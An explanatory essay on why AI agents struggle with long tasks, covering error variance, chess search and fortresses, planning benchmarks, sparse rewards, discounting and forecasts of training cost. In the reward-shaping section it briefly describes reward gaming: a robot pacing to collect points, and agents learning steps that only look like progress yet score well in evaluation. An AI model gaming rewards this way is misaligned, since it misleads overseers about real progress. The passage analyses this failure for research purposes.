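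"The Hot Mess of AI" reports that models' errors become more incoherent the longer they spend reasoning and acting, even after controlling for task difficulty. In a synthetic experiment, variance also came to account for most of the error as models got larger. The title comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis that more intelligent entities behave less as if they were pursuing a single goal. On this view, failures in long runs will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong objective.

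This can be consistent with METR's repeated runs, in which an AI system usually either succeeds at a task every time or fails every time, because those records show only whether each run succeeded. An agent could fail the same task six times for six different reasons. If so, the attempts would disagree, and comparing them might expose the errors, but that wouldn't be enough to produce a correct attempt.

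### Length or harder parts?

The shape of a success curve can't show whether agents fail because they make mistakes on steps they can do or because they reach steps they can't do. Suppose each hour of work has a one-in-ten chance of containing a step that is beyond the agent. The agent then completes 0.9ⁿ of the tasks that last n hours. An agent that can do every step, but has a one-in-ten chance of making a fatal mistake each hour, has the same curve.

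Repeated runs can show whether random slips explain the failures. An agent that slips at random, with an even chance of success, would get the same result in all six of METR's runs on only one task in 32. GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks close to its 50% horizon. Some of the tasks it always failed may have been faulty, or it may have repeated the same avoidable mistake. Still, random slips can't be the main reason for GPT-5's failures at that length.

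Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates in METR's data are nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, which is also hard to explain by length alone. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks should complete only 21% of half-hour tasks.

On METR's suites, success probably declines mostly because of what the longer tasks contain. Length itself matters most when an agent has to carry information through many dependent steps, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals and the web tasks placed inside a longer interaction. Explicit reasoning and better harnesses have already reduced failures of this kind. They help less when the agent lacks a skill the task requires, which is more likely on a long task.

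No one has measured how much each cause contributes to current agents' failures. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

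## When can a machine plan many moves ahead?

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions before carrying it out. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals, the models already had the plan and failed by making mistakes in carrying it out. A planner has to find the right sequence, and it can fail at that even if it would carry out every action perfectly.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses puzzles in which a player traces a path through a grid to collect gems without passing through any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles. In others it leads to a dead end, so the player must plan a route through as many as eight gems before moving.

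### Why search gets expensive

The most thorough method is to try every sequence of moves. With b choices at each move, there are bᵈ sequences of d moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) uses 20 as a rough average number of legal moves in a chess position. Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. The table combines these two numbers. A half-move is one turn by one player.

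| Half-moves ahead | Sequences | Time at 500 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 8 | 26 billion | 51 seconds |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 5.7 hours |
| 12 | 4,100 trillion | 95 days |
| 14 | 1.6 million trillion | 104 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would search only about two half-moves further ahead in the same time. A whole game of 40 moves a side has around 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences of moves.

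Programs can skip much of this work. Once they find one reply that refutes a move, they don't need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the 14-half-move search from 104 years to about five seconds. But the work still grows exponentially with depth, and the program can search only twice as deep in the same time.

Chess programs also search less deeply into moves that look unpromising, so they occasionally miss the best one. *Chess AI* (2021) describes Plaskett's puzzle, in which White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves. Stockfish 14 at first rated Black ahead by the equivalent of nearly three pawns. It found the win only at a nominal depth of 37, because it had searched the winning line less deeply than the others.

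### Stopping early

A program that stops searching before the end of the game needs an estimate of how good the position is for each side. The simplest estimate is a count of the pieces. A chess program with a perfect estimate could look one half-move ahead, compare about 20 positions and pick the best, while a program with a useless estimate would have to search to the end of the game.

AlphaZero gets its estimate from a neural network, a program with many numerical settings that are adjusted during training. For each position, the network predicts the game's result and assigns a probability to each legal move. The search spends most of its time on the more probable moves and uses the network's predictions of the result to judge the positions where it stops. Because the network learned from complete games AlphaZero played against itself, these predictions reflect outcomes far beyond the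 depth of any one search.

According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaZero convincingly beat Stockfish 8 and identified long-term advantages that Stockfish missed. In one game AlphaZero was a pawn down but rated its compensation as more than enough. Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with a formula written by hand, but later versions also use a neural network. The network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles.

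Monroe and Chalmers trained a network on 500 million games of self-play and tested it without any search, having it choose the move it rated most probable. It solved 93.5% of the chess puzzles they gave it, where a solution counted only if every move was right. When it instead compared the positions one half-move ahead, it solved 97.6%. So a program can play well many moves into a game without calculating many moves ahead, if training has given it good estimates.

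### A draw that Stockfish scored as a win

In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side cannot win but can stop the other side from making progress. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post, gives a simple example. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but cannot break through, and Black can move the king back and forth forever. Stockfish scored the position as winning for White until its search came within reach of the fifty-move rule, under which the game is drawn if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

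That draw can be up to 100 half-moves away. Until the search reaches it, White still has the extra rooks in every position the search examines, so searching deeper repeats the mistake. A person can recognise the draw without following any line to its end, by noticing that White's pieces can't get through.

The same thing happened in a tournament game that Monroe and Chalmers describe. Leela Chess Zero, using one of their networks, built a fortress against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish scored the position at +7 for itself, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network, without search, put the chance of a draw at 76% and strongly preferred the only move that saved the game.

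Learned estimates are still wrong about some fortresses. According to the forum post, Leela did no better than Stockfish on the post's constructed positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) lists variations on a blocked position named after the physicist Roger Penrose. Stockfish's errors on these variations depended on details that didn't affect the result. Moving White's king to the centre kept the position drawn but made Stockfish's score even worse for White. When both sides had extra bishops, Stockfish correctly scored the position as a draw.

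These examples may be out of date, since Stockfish's developers say that version 18, from 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better. According to a commenter on the forum post, this took so long because every change to Stockfish has to pass test games, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them hadn't been worth the added complexity. A program can evidently beat every human player and still misjudge some positions that a beginner would understand.

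### What games supply

Chess has exact rules and both players can see the whole board, so a program can work out the position after a sequence of 30 half-moves as reliably as after one. A network can also learn from hundreds of millions of games, because games are easy to restart and always end in a definite result.

A shopkeeper considering a price rise has none of these advantages. She doesn't know exactly how customers will react, can't see what her competitors are planning and can't go back in time to try a different price. If she has a bad year, she may never find out whether the price or the weather caused it.

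Barak and Edelman's argument about long-term strategy depends partly on this difference. They note that in chess, the only explanation for a queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. They think such plans are far less useful in the real world, where unpredictable events keep disrupting them.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

Without exact rules, a planner needs a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to. To look ten steps ahead, it predicts one step at a time, starting each prediction from the last, so errors carry over. If the shopkeeper's forecast overestimates sales growth by 2% a week, it will be 22% too high after ten weeks and 180% too high after a year. The model may also have to make predictions from situations that never occur in reality, for which it has no data.

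Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead. They controlled the planning horizon with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to just under 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, and the planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The horizon is 2 steps when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

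They proved an upper limit on how much a planner loses compared with the best possible plan. It holds with high probability:

loss ≤ R(g − γ) / ((1 − g)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(L / 2n)

- γ is the discount factor the planner uses.
- g is the discount factor used to judge the results, and is at least as large as γ.
- R is the largest reward available in one step.
- n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each situation.
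- L grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies that could be the best one at this γ.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches g. The part after it is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 100, so the planner would need at least 10,000 times as many observations to keep the second loss from growing. The formula gives a worst-case limit, and actual losses can be much smaller.

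A longer horizon also increases the number of strategies that could be best. When γ is 0, a planner that knows the rewards takes the largest immediate one. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible strategies, and when γ is close to 1, at least 256 of them could be best, depending on what the actions lead to. With so many candidates and little data, one of them can easily look best by chance.

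Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size. The planner observed between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, built a model from them and chose a strategy. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, even though the researchers judged the resulting strategies at 0.99. The planner did best when it planned less than three steps ahead, although rewards 100 steps away still mattered.

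A shorter horizon can help even when the planner has the exact rules, if it can examine only a small sample of possible futures. In another of their tests, the best planning depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also gives evidence for shorter horizons, especially when the planner can't see the whole situation.

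The best planning horizon can vary from one situation to another. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a system that learns how much error builds up around each situation and plans further ahead where its model is more accurate. The system learned more efficiently than the methods the paper compared it with.

These are small artificial problems, so they don't show how many years ahead a company should plan. But they do suggest that a machine with a more accurate model of the world than people have could usefully plan further ahead than they can, at least where events are predictable enough to model.

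### Language models and planning puzzles

Researchers test planning in language models with formal problems, which have rules as exact as those of chess. Each problem specifies some objects, a starting state, a goal and the available actions. For example, a plan to deliver a package from Paris to London might be to load the package onto a truck, drive the truck to London and unload the package. A program can check whether any proposed plan works.

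Early language models were bad at planning many moves ahead. PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, includes Blocksworld problems, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that these problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps, yet language models couldn't solve them reliably. When researchers replaced the meaningful names in the problems with random strings, the models failed almost completely.

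In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that newer models, trained to reason before answering, had a similar weakness. They tested the models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

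Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size where the reasoning models failed completely, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might face fundamental barriers.

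The models failed even when they had the method, so much of the problem was probably carrying out the plan. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the six-disk Tower of Hanoi 53% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. The drop is this steep only because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The models' actual accuracy fell to near zero at about eight disks.

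A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the models' mistakes, however. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within 50 moves with twelve. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

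*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas finding the shortest solution to a blocks puzzle requires search. In a preliminary test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote programs to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the full solution has 32,767 moves. The models could clearly produce the method, but it's famous and they could have learned it from textbooks, so the test doesn't show that they can plan in unfamiliar situations.

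*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. Models shouldn't lose marks for failing to solve these, but their failures with three pairs still count because that puzzle can be solved.

### Language models against classical planners

Classical planners are search programs that specialise in formal planning problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with one such planner, Fast Downward, on five kinds of problem. It found the models promising but recommended combining them with classical planners for consistent results.

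Corrêa and colleagues' results are more favourable to language models. They created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues later added models from 2026 to their paper.

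| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a puzzle despite the random names, and its training may have helped it there. But on the four kinds of problem it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer with random names than with normal ones, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

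PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems are therefore no longer very hard for the best models. Shojaee and colleagues found a real drop in accuracy in the models of early 2025, but it didn't reflect a fundamental barrier to writing long plans. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

A long plan doesn't always require much looking ahead. On Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which works for any number of blocks. The language models did especially well on problems with repetitive actions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, one wrong push can make the goal impossible. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems, while the best classical planner solved 22. On Rovers, which involves managing resources, Gemini solved 16 problems and the classical planner LAMA solved 34.

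Classical planners also remain far better at finding the shortest plan, and they need much less computing power. They often solve a problem within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. An agent with tools could run a classical planner when it needs one. Its main difficulty would then be describing the real situation accurately enough for the plan to be useful.

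### How far ahead people look

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game like tic-tac-toe in which two players try to get four in a row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. They built a computer model that searches possible moves, estimates the value of each position and sometimes overlooks part of the board. For each player, they adjusted the model until its moves matched that player's as closely as possible. They then measured how far ahead the adjusted model looked.

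The estimated planning depth was usually four to six moves, counting both players' turns, which is more than people report when asked and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that only the first few moves amount to a concrete plan. Their model also tends to keep searching after it has settled on a move, and the estimates are lower when they correct for this.

There are 45 million possible sequences of five moves from an empty board. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a similar model of an expert player, based on the same data, that reaches about the same depth by extending its search only 636 times. If these models are right, people are very selective about which moves they consider.

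In one experiment, 30 people played five sessions. Between the first and the last, their planning depth increased by about one move and their playing strength by 90 Elo points. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose by nearly one move over 100 games.

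Deeper planning didn't always lead to better play. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they looked further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts at chess and Go also benefit from knowing less obvious features, which players learn only through long experience or teaching. AlphaZero's network learns this kind of knowledge by playing against itself.

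## Is it harder to train a system on long tasks?

AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions from the results of complete games. Developers train language-model agents in a similar way, by scoring many attempts at a task. Longer tasks make this harder because successes are rarer, it is less clear which actions led to them, and each attempt takes more time and computing power.

### Rare successes

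If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the system has nothing to learn from. Researchers call a reward sparse when a system seldom receives it. Barak and Edelman argue, in the fourth claim of their essay, that the learning signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. They consider a system that gets a reward only after its last step and risks reaching a dead end at every earlier step. The table assumes a 1% risk per step and counts every attempt at its full length.

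| Steps in the task | Runs that avoid every dead end | Attempts per surviving run | Steps of practice per surviving run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 273 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 23 million |

If each step has a 1% risk of ruining the run, lengthening a task from 100 steps to 1,000 means that each surviving run takes about 85,000 times as many steps to get, counting the failed runs. But 37% of 1,000-step runs survive if the system learns to reduce the risk to 0.1%. The risk is also lower when the system can undo its mistakes. For example, a harness can restore a saved copy of a computer, but it can't unsend an email to a customer.

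Barak and Edelman infer that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token, even if the systems later make decisions over long periods. They doubt that learning on the job would change such a system much. They expect training to cover about a trillion tokens, while a worker takes in about 2 million a year. At that rate, a worker would need 500,000 years to take in the training data, although the essay gives 5 million.

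### Credit for single actions

A single score for a whole run doesn't show which actions helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. The simplest training methods apply the same score to every action. If an agent chooses a good approach on its first turn but fails because of a careless mistake on its eightieth, it becomes less likely to repeat either. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that training on a longer run adjusts more actions based on the same score.

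Averaging over many runs can separate good actions from bad ones, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose one choice raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. A standard statistical test would need about 390 runs with each option to detect the difference four times out of five. If the choice adds only one percentage point, the test would need about 39,000 runs with each.

There is no general rule for how much the noise in training grows with task length. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, it depends on how the actions in a run are related and which runs the system happens to try, among other things. The survey also describes a 2025 study, RAGEN, in which agents that got feedback only at the end of each run fell into an "echo trap" of safe, repetitive behaviour. This one study doesn't show how common the problem is.

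### Longer attempts

With a fixed computing budget, a developer can run only a tenth as many attempts at a task that is ten times as long. The wait for results can be a bigger obstacle than the computing budget. If a task takes a month because it depends on how customers react, the system gets only twelve rounds of feedback a year. Running thousands of copies at once would add attempts to each round, but each round would still take a month.

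### What discounting leaves out

Developers can make learning easier by having the system give less weight to distant rewards. They do this with the discount factor γ from Jiang and colleagues' planning experiments, and researchers often call the resulting planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. This is what a reward of 100 points is worth to the system in advance:

| γ | Effective horizon | 100 steps before the reward | 1,000 steps before the reward |
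|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.003 points | Practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37 points | 0.004 points |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90 points | 37 points |

The middle row matches the survival rates above because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance at each step that the run ends. A system with this discount factor would take 1 point now over 100 points in 500 steps, because the later reward is worth 0.66 points after discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999, the later reward would be worth 61 points, so the system would wait for it.

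Discounting removes much of the noise from later events, but the system learns little about actions whose benefits come late. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat people despite this limitation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reports that it played well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a typical game lasts about 20. If two minutes was its effective horizon, then at the start of a game, a win at the end counted for less than 0.01% of its full value. The program's whole-game strategy was mediocre, but its skill in fast combat made up for it.

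### When length costs little

Length alone doesn't have to make learning much harder. In 2018, two researchers, Jiang and Agarwal, conjectured that the number of attempts a system needs grows in proportion to the length of the task. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong with an algorithm for which the number grows far more slowly. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, it needs at most this many attempts:

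S⁵ × A⁴ × (log H)³ / ε³

- S is the number of different situations the system can be in.
- A is the number of actions it can choose from.
- H is the number of steps in each attempt.
- ε (epsilon) is how far the final strategy may fall short of the best one.

Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log H, so the limit on the number of attempts rises only about eightfold. The algorithm achieves this by reusing its observations. After turning left at a junction, it can use the result to evaluate every strategy that turns left there. A long attempt also provides more observations than a short one.

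The proof assumes a finite number of situations, no negative rewards, and a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, however long the attempt lasts. Wang and colleagues also count attempts instead of steps. A 10,000-step attempt contains 100 times as many steps as a 100-step one, so the limit on total practice, measured in steps, could still rise about 800-fold.

The number of situations, S, is the main obstacle to applying this result to real work. With 1,000 situations, S⁵ is a thousand trillion. An agent on a long project also keeps meeting new situations, so S grows with the length of the task.

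A combination lock shows how both this result and Barak and Edelman's claim can be true. To open it, someone must enter 20 digits in order. If the lock jams at the first wrong digit and shows where it jammed, a methodical person needs at most 181 attempts. If it reveals only whether the whole combination was right, that person may have to try 100 billion billion combinations. The reward comes at the end in both cases. A system that guesses at random and learns only from success has a hopeless task even when the lock shows where it jammed, because the system doesn't use that information.

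### Delay and all-or-nothing rewards

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) explains why common training methods succeed on some long tasks even though they explore at random. In the worst case, such methods might have to try nearly every possible sequence of actions. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game with three actions, that would take about 10²⁵ steps of practice, but two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million.

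An exam with 20 questions and four options for each shows how much partial credit can help. If students learn only whether every answer was right, they may have to try about a trillion answer sheets. But if they learn their total score, they can fill in 400 sheets at random and compare the average score for each option on each question. That is almost certainly enough to work out every answer, even without seeing the marks for individual questions.

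Laidlaw and colleagues measure this difference with their own version of the effective horizon, which is unrelated to 1/(1 − γ). They imagine a simple algorithm that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It completes each run with random actions, does this m times for each sequence, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward. Then it repeats the process for the next step. The effective horizon is

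H = k + log_A m

Here A is the number of available actions, and k and m are set to find the best strategy at least half the time with the least practice. The total amount of practice is T² × Aᴴ steps for a task of T steps, so it grows exponentially with H rather than with T. When only one exact sequence earns a reward, H is about as large as T. When each correct action earns a point, H is small and hardly grows with T, even if the system receives all the points at the end.

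The team tested this on 155 game environments lasting 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, the action with the best average result when followed by random play was always optimal. PPO found the best strategy in 77% of those environments and in only 29% of the others. In the environments PPO solved, predictions from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of practice PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

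These environments always respond to the same actions in the same way and offer a limited set of actions. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to similar ones. Calculating the measure requires a complete map of the environment, so a developer couldn't use it to predict the cost of training an agent for office work.

But the idea helps explain why reinforcement learning works on language models at all. The algorithm can use an already trained system to finish its runs, instead of random actions. Random tokens would almost never fix a software bug, but a model that has read a lot of code may succeed in one attempt out of ten.

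### Cotra's forecast

The 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, assumed that training costs rise in proportion to the horizon. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (the TAI of her title), meaning AI that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her formula counts arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

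- F is the number of operations per subjective second, the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second.
- H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- K and α are constants that determine how many stretches of experience of length H the training requires.

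Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, because people take hours to learn an unfamiliar game. With 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 billion parameters, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. A horizon of one minute would cut the cost by a factor of 60.

She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible for transformative AI, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI summarised her estimates for models with about as much processing power as a brain. The remaining weight in her forecast went to other ways of estimating how much computation training would need.

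| Effective horizon length | Central estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

She argued for long horizons on the grounds that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

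Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, which now looks late. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which reduced the computation needed for a given result much faster than she had assumed. Algorithmic progress and growth in computing power together increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The post also argues that the horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because existing systems can do tasks that take people hours.

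That last argument depends on treating two different lengths as the same. Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to judge a change to the model during training, whereas METR's is the length of task that the trained model can complete. A model trained on short stretches may be able to do long tasks, so METR's results can't rule out a short horizon in Cotra's sense.

The computation needed for training may also rise in proportion to the horizon. METR's measured horizon grew about 90-fold between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At 10.7-fold a year, effective computation would have grown about 600-fold over the same period, more than enough for a proportional increase.

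Cotra also listed reasons why the horizon might turn out shorter, and they describe much of what developers later did. People can give a model immediate rewards for behaviour that is likely to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Models can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments. Training for a long task may also require only a few long examples. If a million training examples last one step each and ten last 10,000 steps each, the average length is only about 1.1 steps.

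### Bits per token

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares how much information different kinds of training provide. He counts it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. These are his estimates of the most a model could learn:

| Kind of training | Tokens per signal | Information per token |
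|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, at the start | 1 | Up to 16 bits |
| Predicting text, for most of training | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks of about 1.5 human hours | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

A pass-or-fail score provides a full bit only when the model passes half the time. If the model nearly always fails, another failure provides almost no information. If each step has a 1% risk of a dead end, and every run that avoids dead ends succeeds, an attempt at a 100-step task provides 0.95 bits on average and an attempt at a 1,000-step task about 0.0007. The longer attempt also has ten times as many steps, so the information per step falls nearly 14,000-fold. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes information per FLOP as samples per FLOP times information per sample.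 In this example, both factors fall as the task gets longer.

Ord warns that these are upper limits and that some bits of information are worth more than others. One bit about whether a repair worked may be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of a careless internet comment. A large but constant disadvantage would also make reinforcement learning less efficient without reducing the improvement from each further tenfold increase in training.

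Some evidence suggests that further increases in reinforcement learning bring small gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much computation when answering. He argues that the rapid gains of 2025 were possible only because reinforcement learning had started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Measured horizons have also kept growing since Ord wrote, so the low information per token hasn't yet stopped progress on long tasks.

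He thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills very well. He expects models to improve on the tasks developers train them on, but to gain fewer unplanned abilities than they did when developers scaled up text prediction. The weaker results on tasks that call for judgement are consistent with this, but those tasks are also harder to score, which could explain the difference even if models' skills have not become narrower.

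### Rewards along the way

One remedy is to reward progress before the task is finished. If a 1,000-step task has a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the risk of a dead end is still 1% per step, 37% of runs reach the first checkpoint, while only 0.004% reach the end. Many more runs therefore earn a reward, so the system can learn to do the first stretch well, then the second.

Badly chosen checkpoints can train the wrong behavior. A robot that earns a point each time it approaches a door may learn to walk back and forth in front of it. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by also taking points away when the robot moves back, so pacing earns nothing overall and the added rewards don't change the best strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped-reward versions of 33 grid puzzles. Their effective horizon only partly predicted how shaping affected training, with correlations between predicted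 and actual changes of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

Chen and colleagues surveyed papers on language-model agents and found the same response across them: as tasks get longer and final scores become less informative, researchers build models that score individual steps. Chen and colleagues worry that training and evaluation scores may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to produce steps that only look like progress and still score well in evaluation.

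In some long tasks, nobody knows what progress looks like partway through. *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) describes an attempt to train a system on problems from the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question in algebra. The system has to simplify an expression through a long series of allowed moves, and the researchers found it hard to design good intermediate rewards. Training a system in company strategy would present the same difficulty, because a quarter of rising sales can reflect success or discounts that hurt the business later.

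### Starting with shorter tasks

Developers can also start with short tasks and lengthen them as the system improves, so that it never needs 23,000 attempts to succeed once. A pass-or-fail score provides the most information on tasks the system completes half the time. The length of those tasks grows from 69 steps to 693 as the system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step.

In the algebra experiment, the researchers limited how many moves the system could make in each attempt. The system could never solve a problem that needed more moves than the limit, but too high a limit slowed training considerably. They tried fixed limits of 200 and 400 moves, and a limit that changed during training.

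DeepSeek's reasoning models also came to make longer attempts. Ord reports that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Those figures come from the finished models, so we can't tell from them how DeepSeek scheduled its training.

Training on long tasks may be partly unnecessary if skills carry over from short ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines a system as generalising over the horizon if training it to reach nearby goals also makes it more successful at reaching distant ones. For example, a delivery robot that has practised only short trips may manage a long one if it can pick a nearby point on the way, go there and repeat.

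Sinha and colleagues' running-total test suggests that something similar happens in language models. R1, which DeepSeek built from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, could do far more steps in a single turn than V3. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 on that exact task, so the step-by-step reasoning it learned on other problems probably transferred. But every step in the test was the same simple operation, which is about the easiest case for transfer.

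## Is a month-long task more than many short ones?

Training on short tasks might be enough if long projects were just short tasks put together. An agent that could do a week's work could then do a year's, as long as something divided up the work and kept track of the pieces. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers this possibility in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a March 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

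A task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging one failing test, is hard for several people to share because each action depends on everything that came before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but the parts still affect each other. The rules of the game, for example, depend on how the graphics work. A month-long project is easier to divide. After someone writes a design document for an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock.

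Few tasks seem to be year-long in the way that debugging a test is an hour-long task. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. Most software projects that take many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some would assign the work as managers, and with good records no agent would have to remember the whole project.

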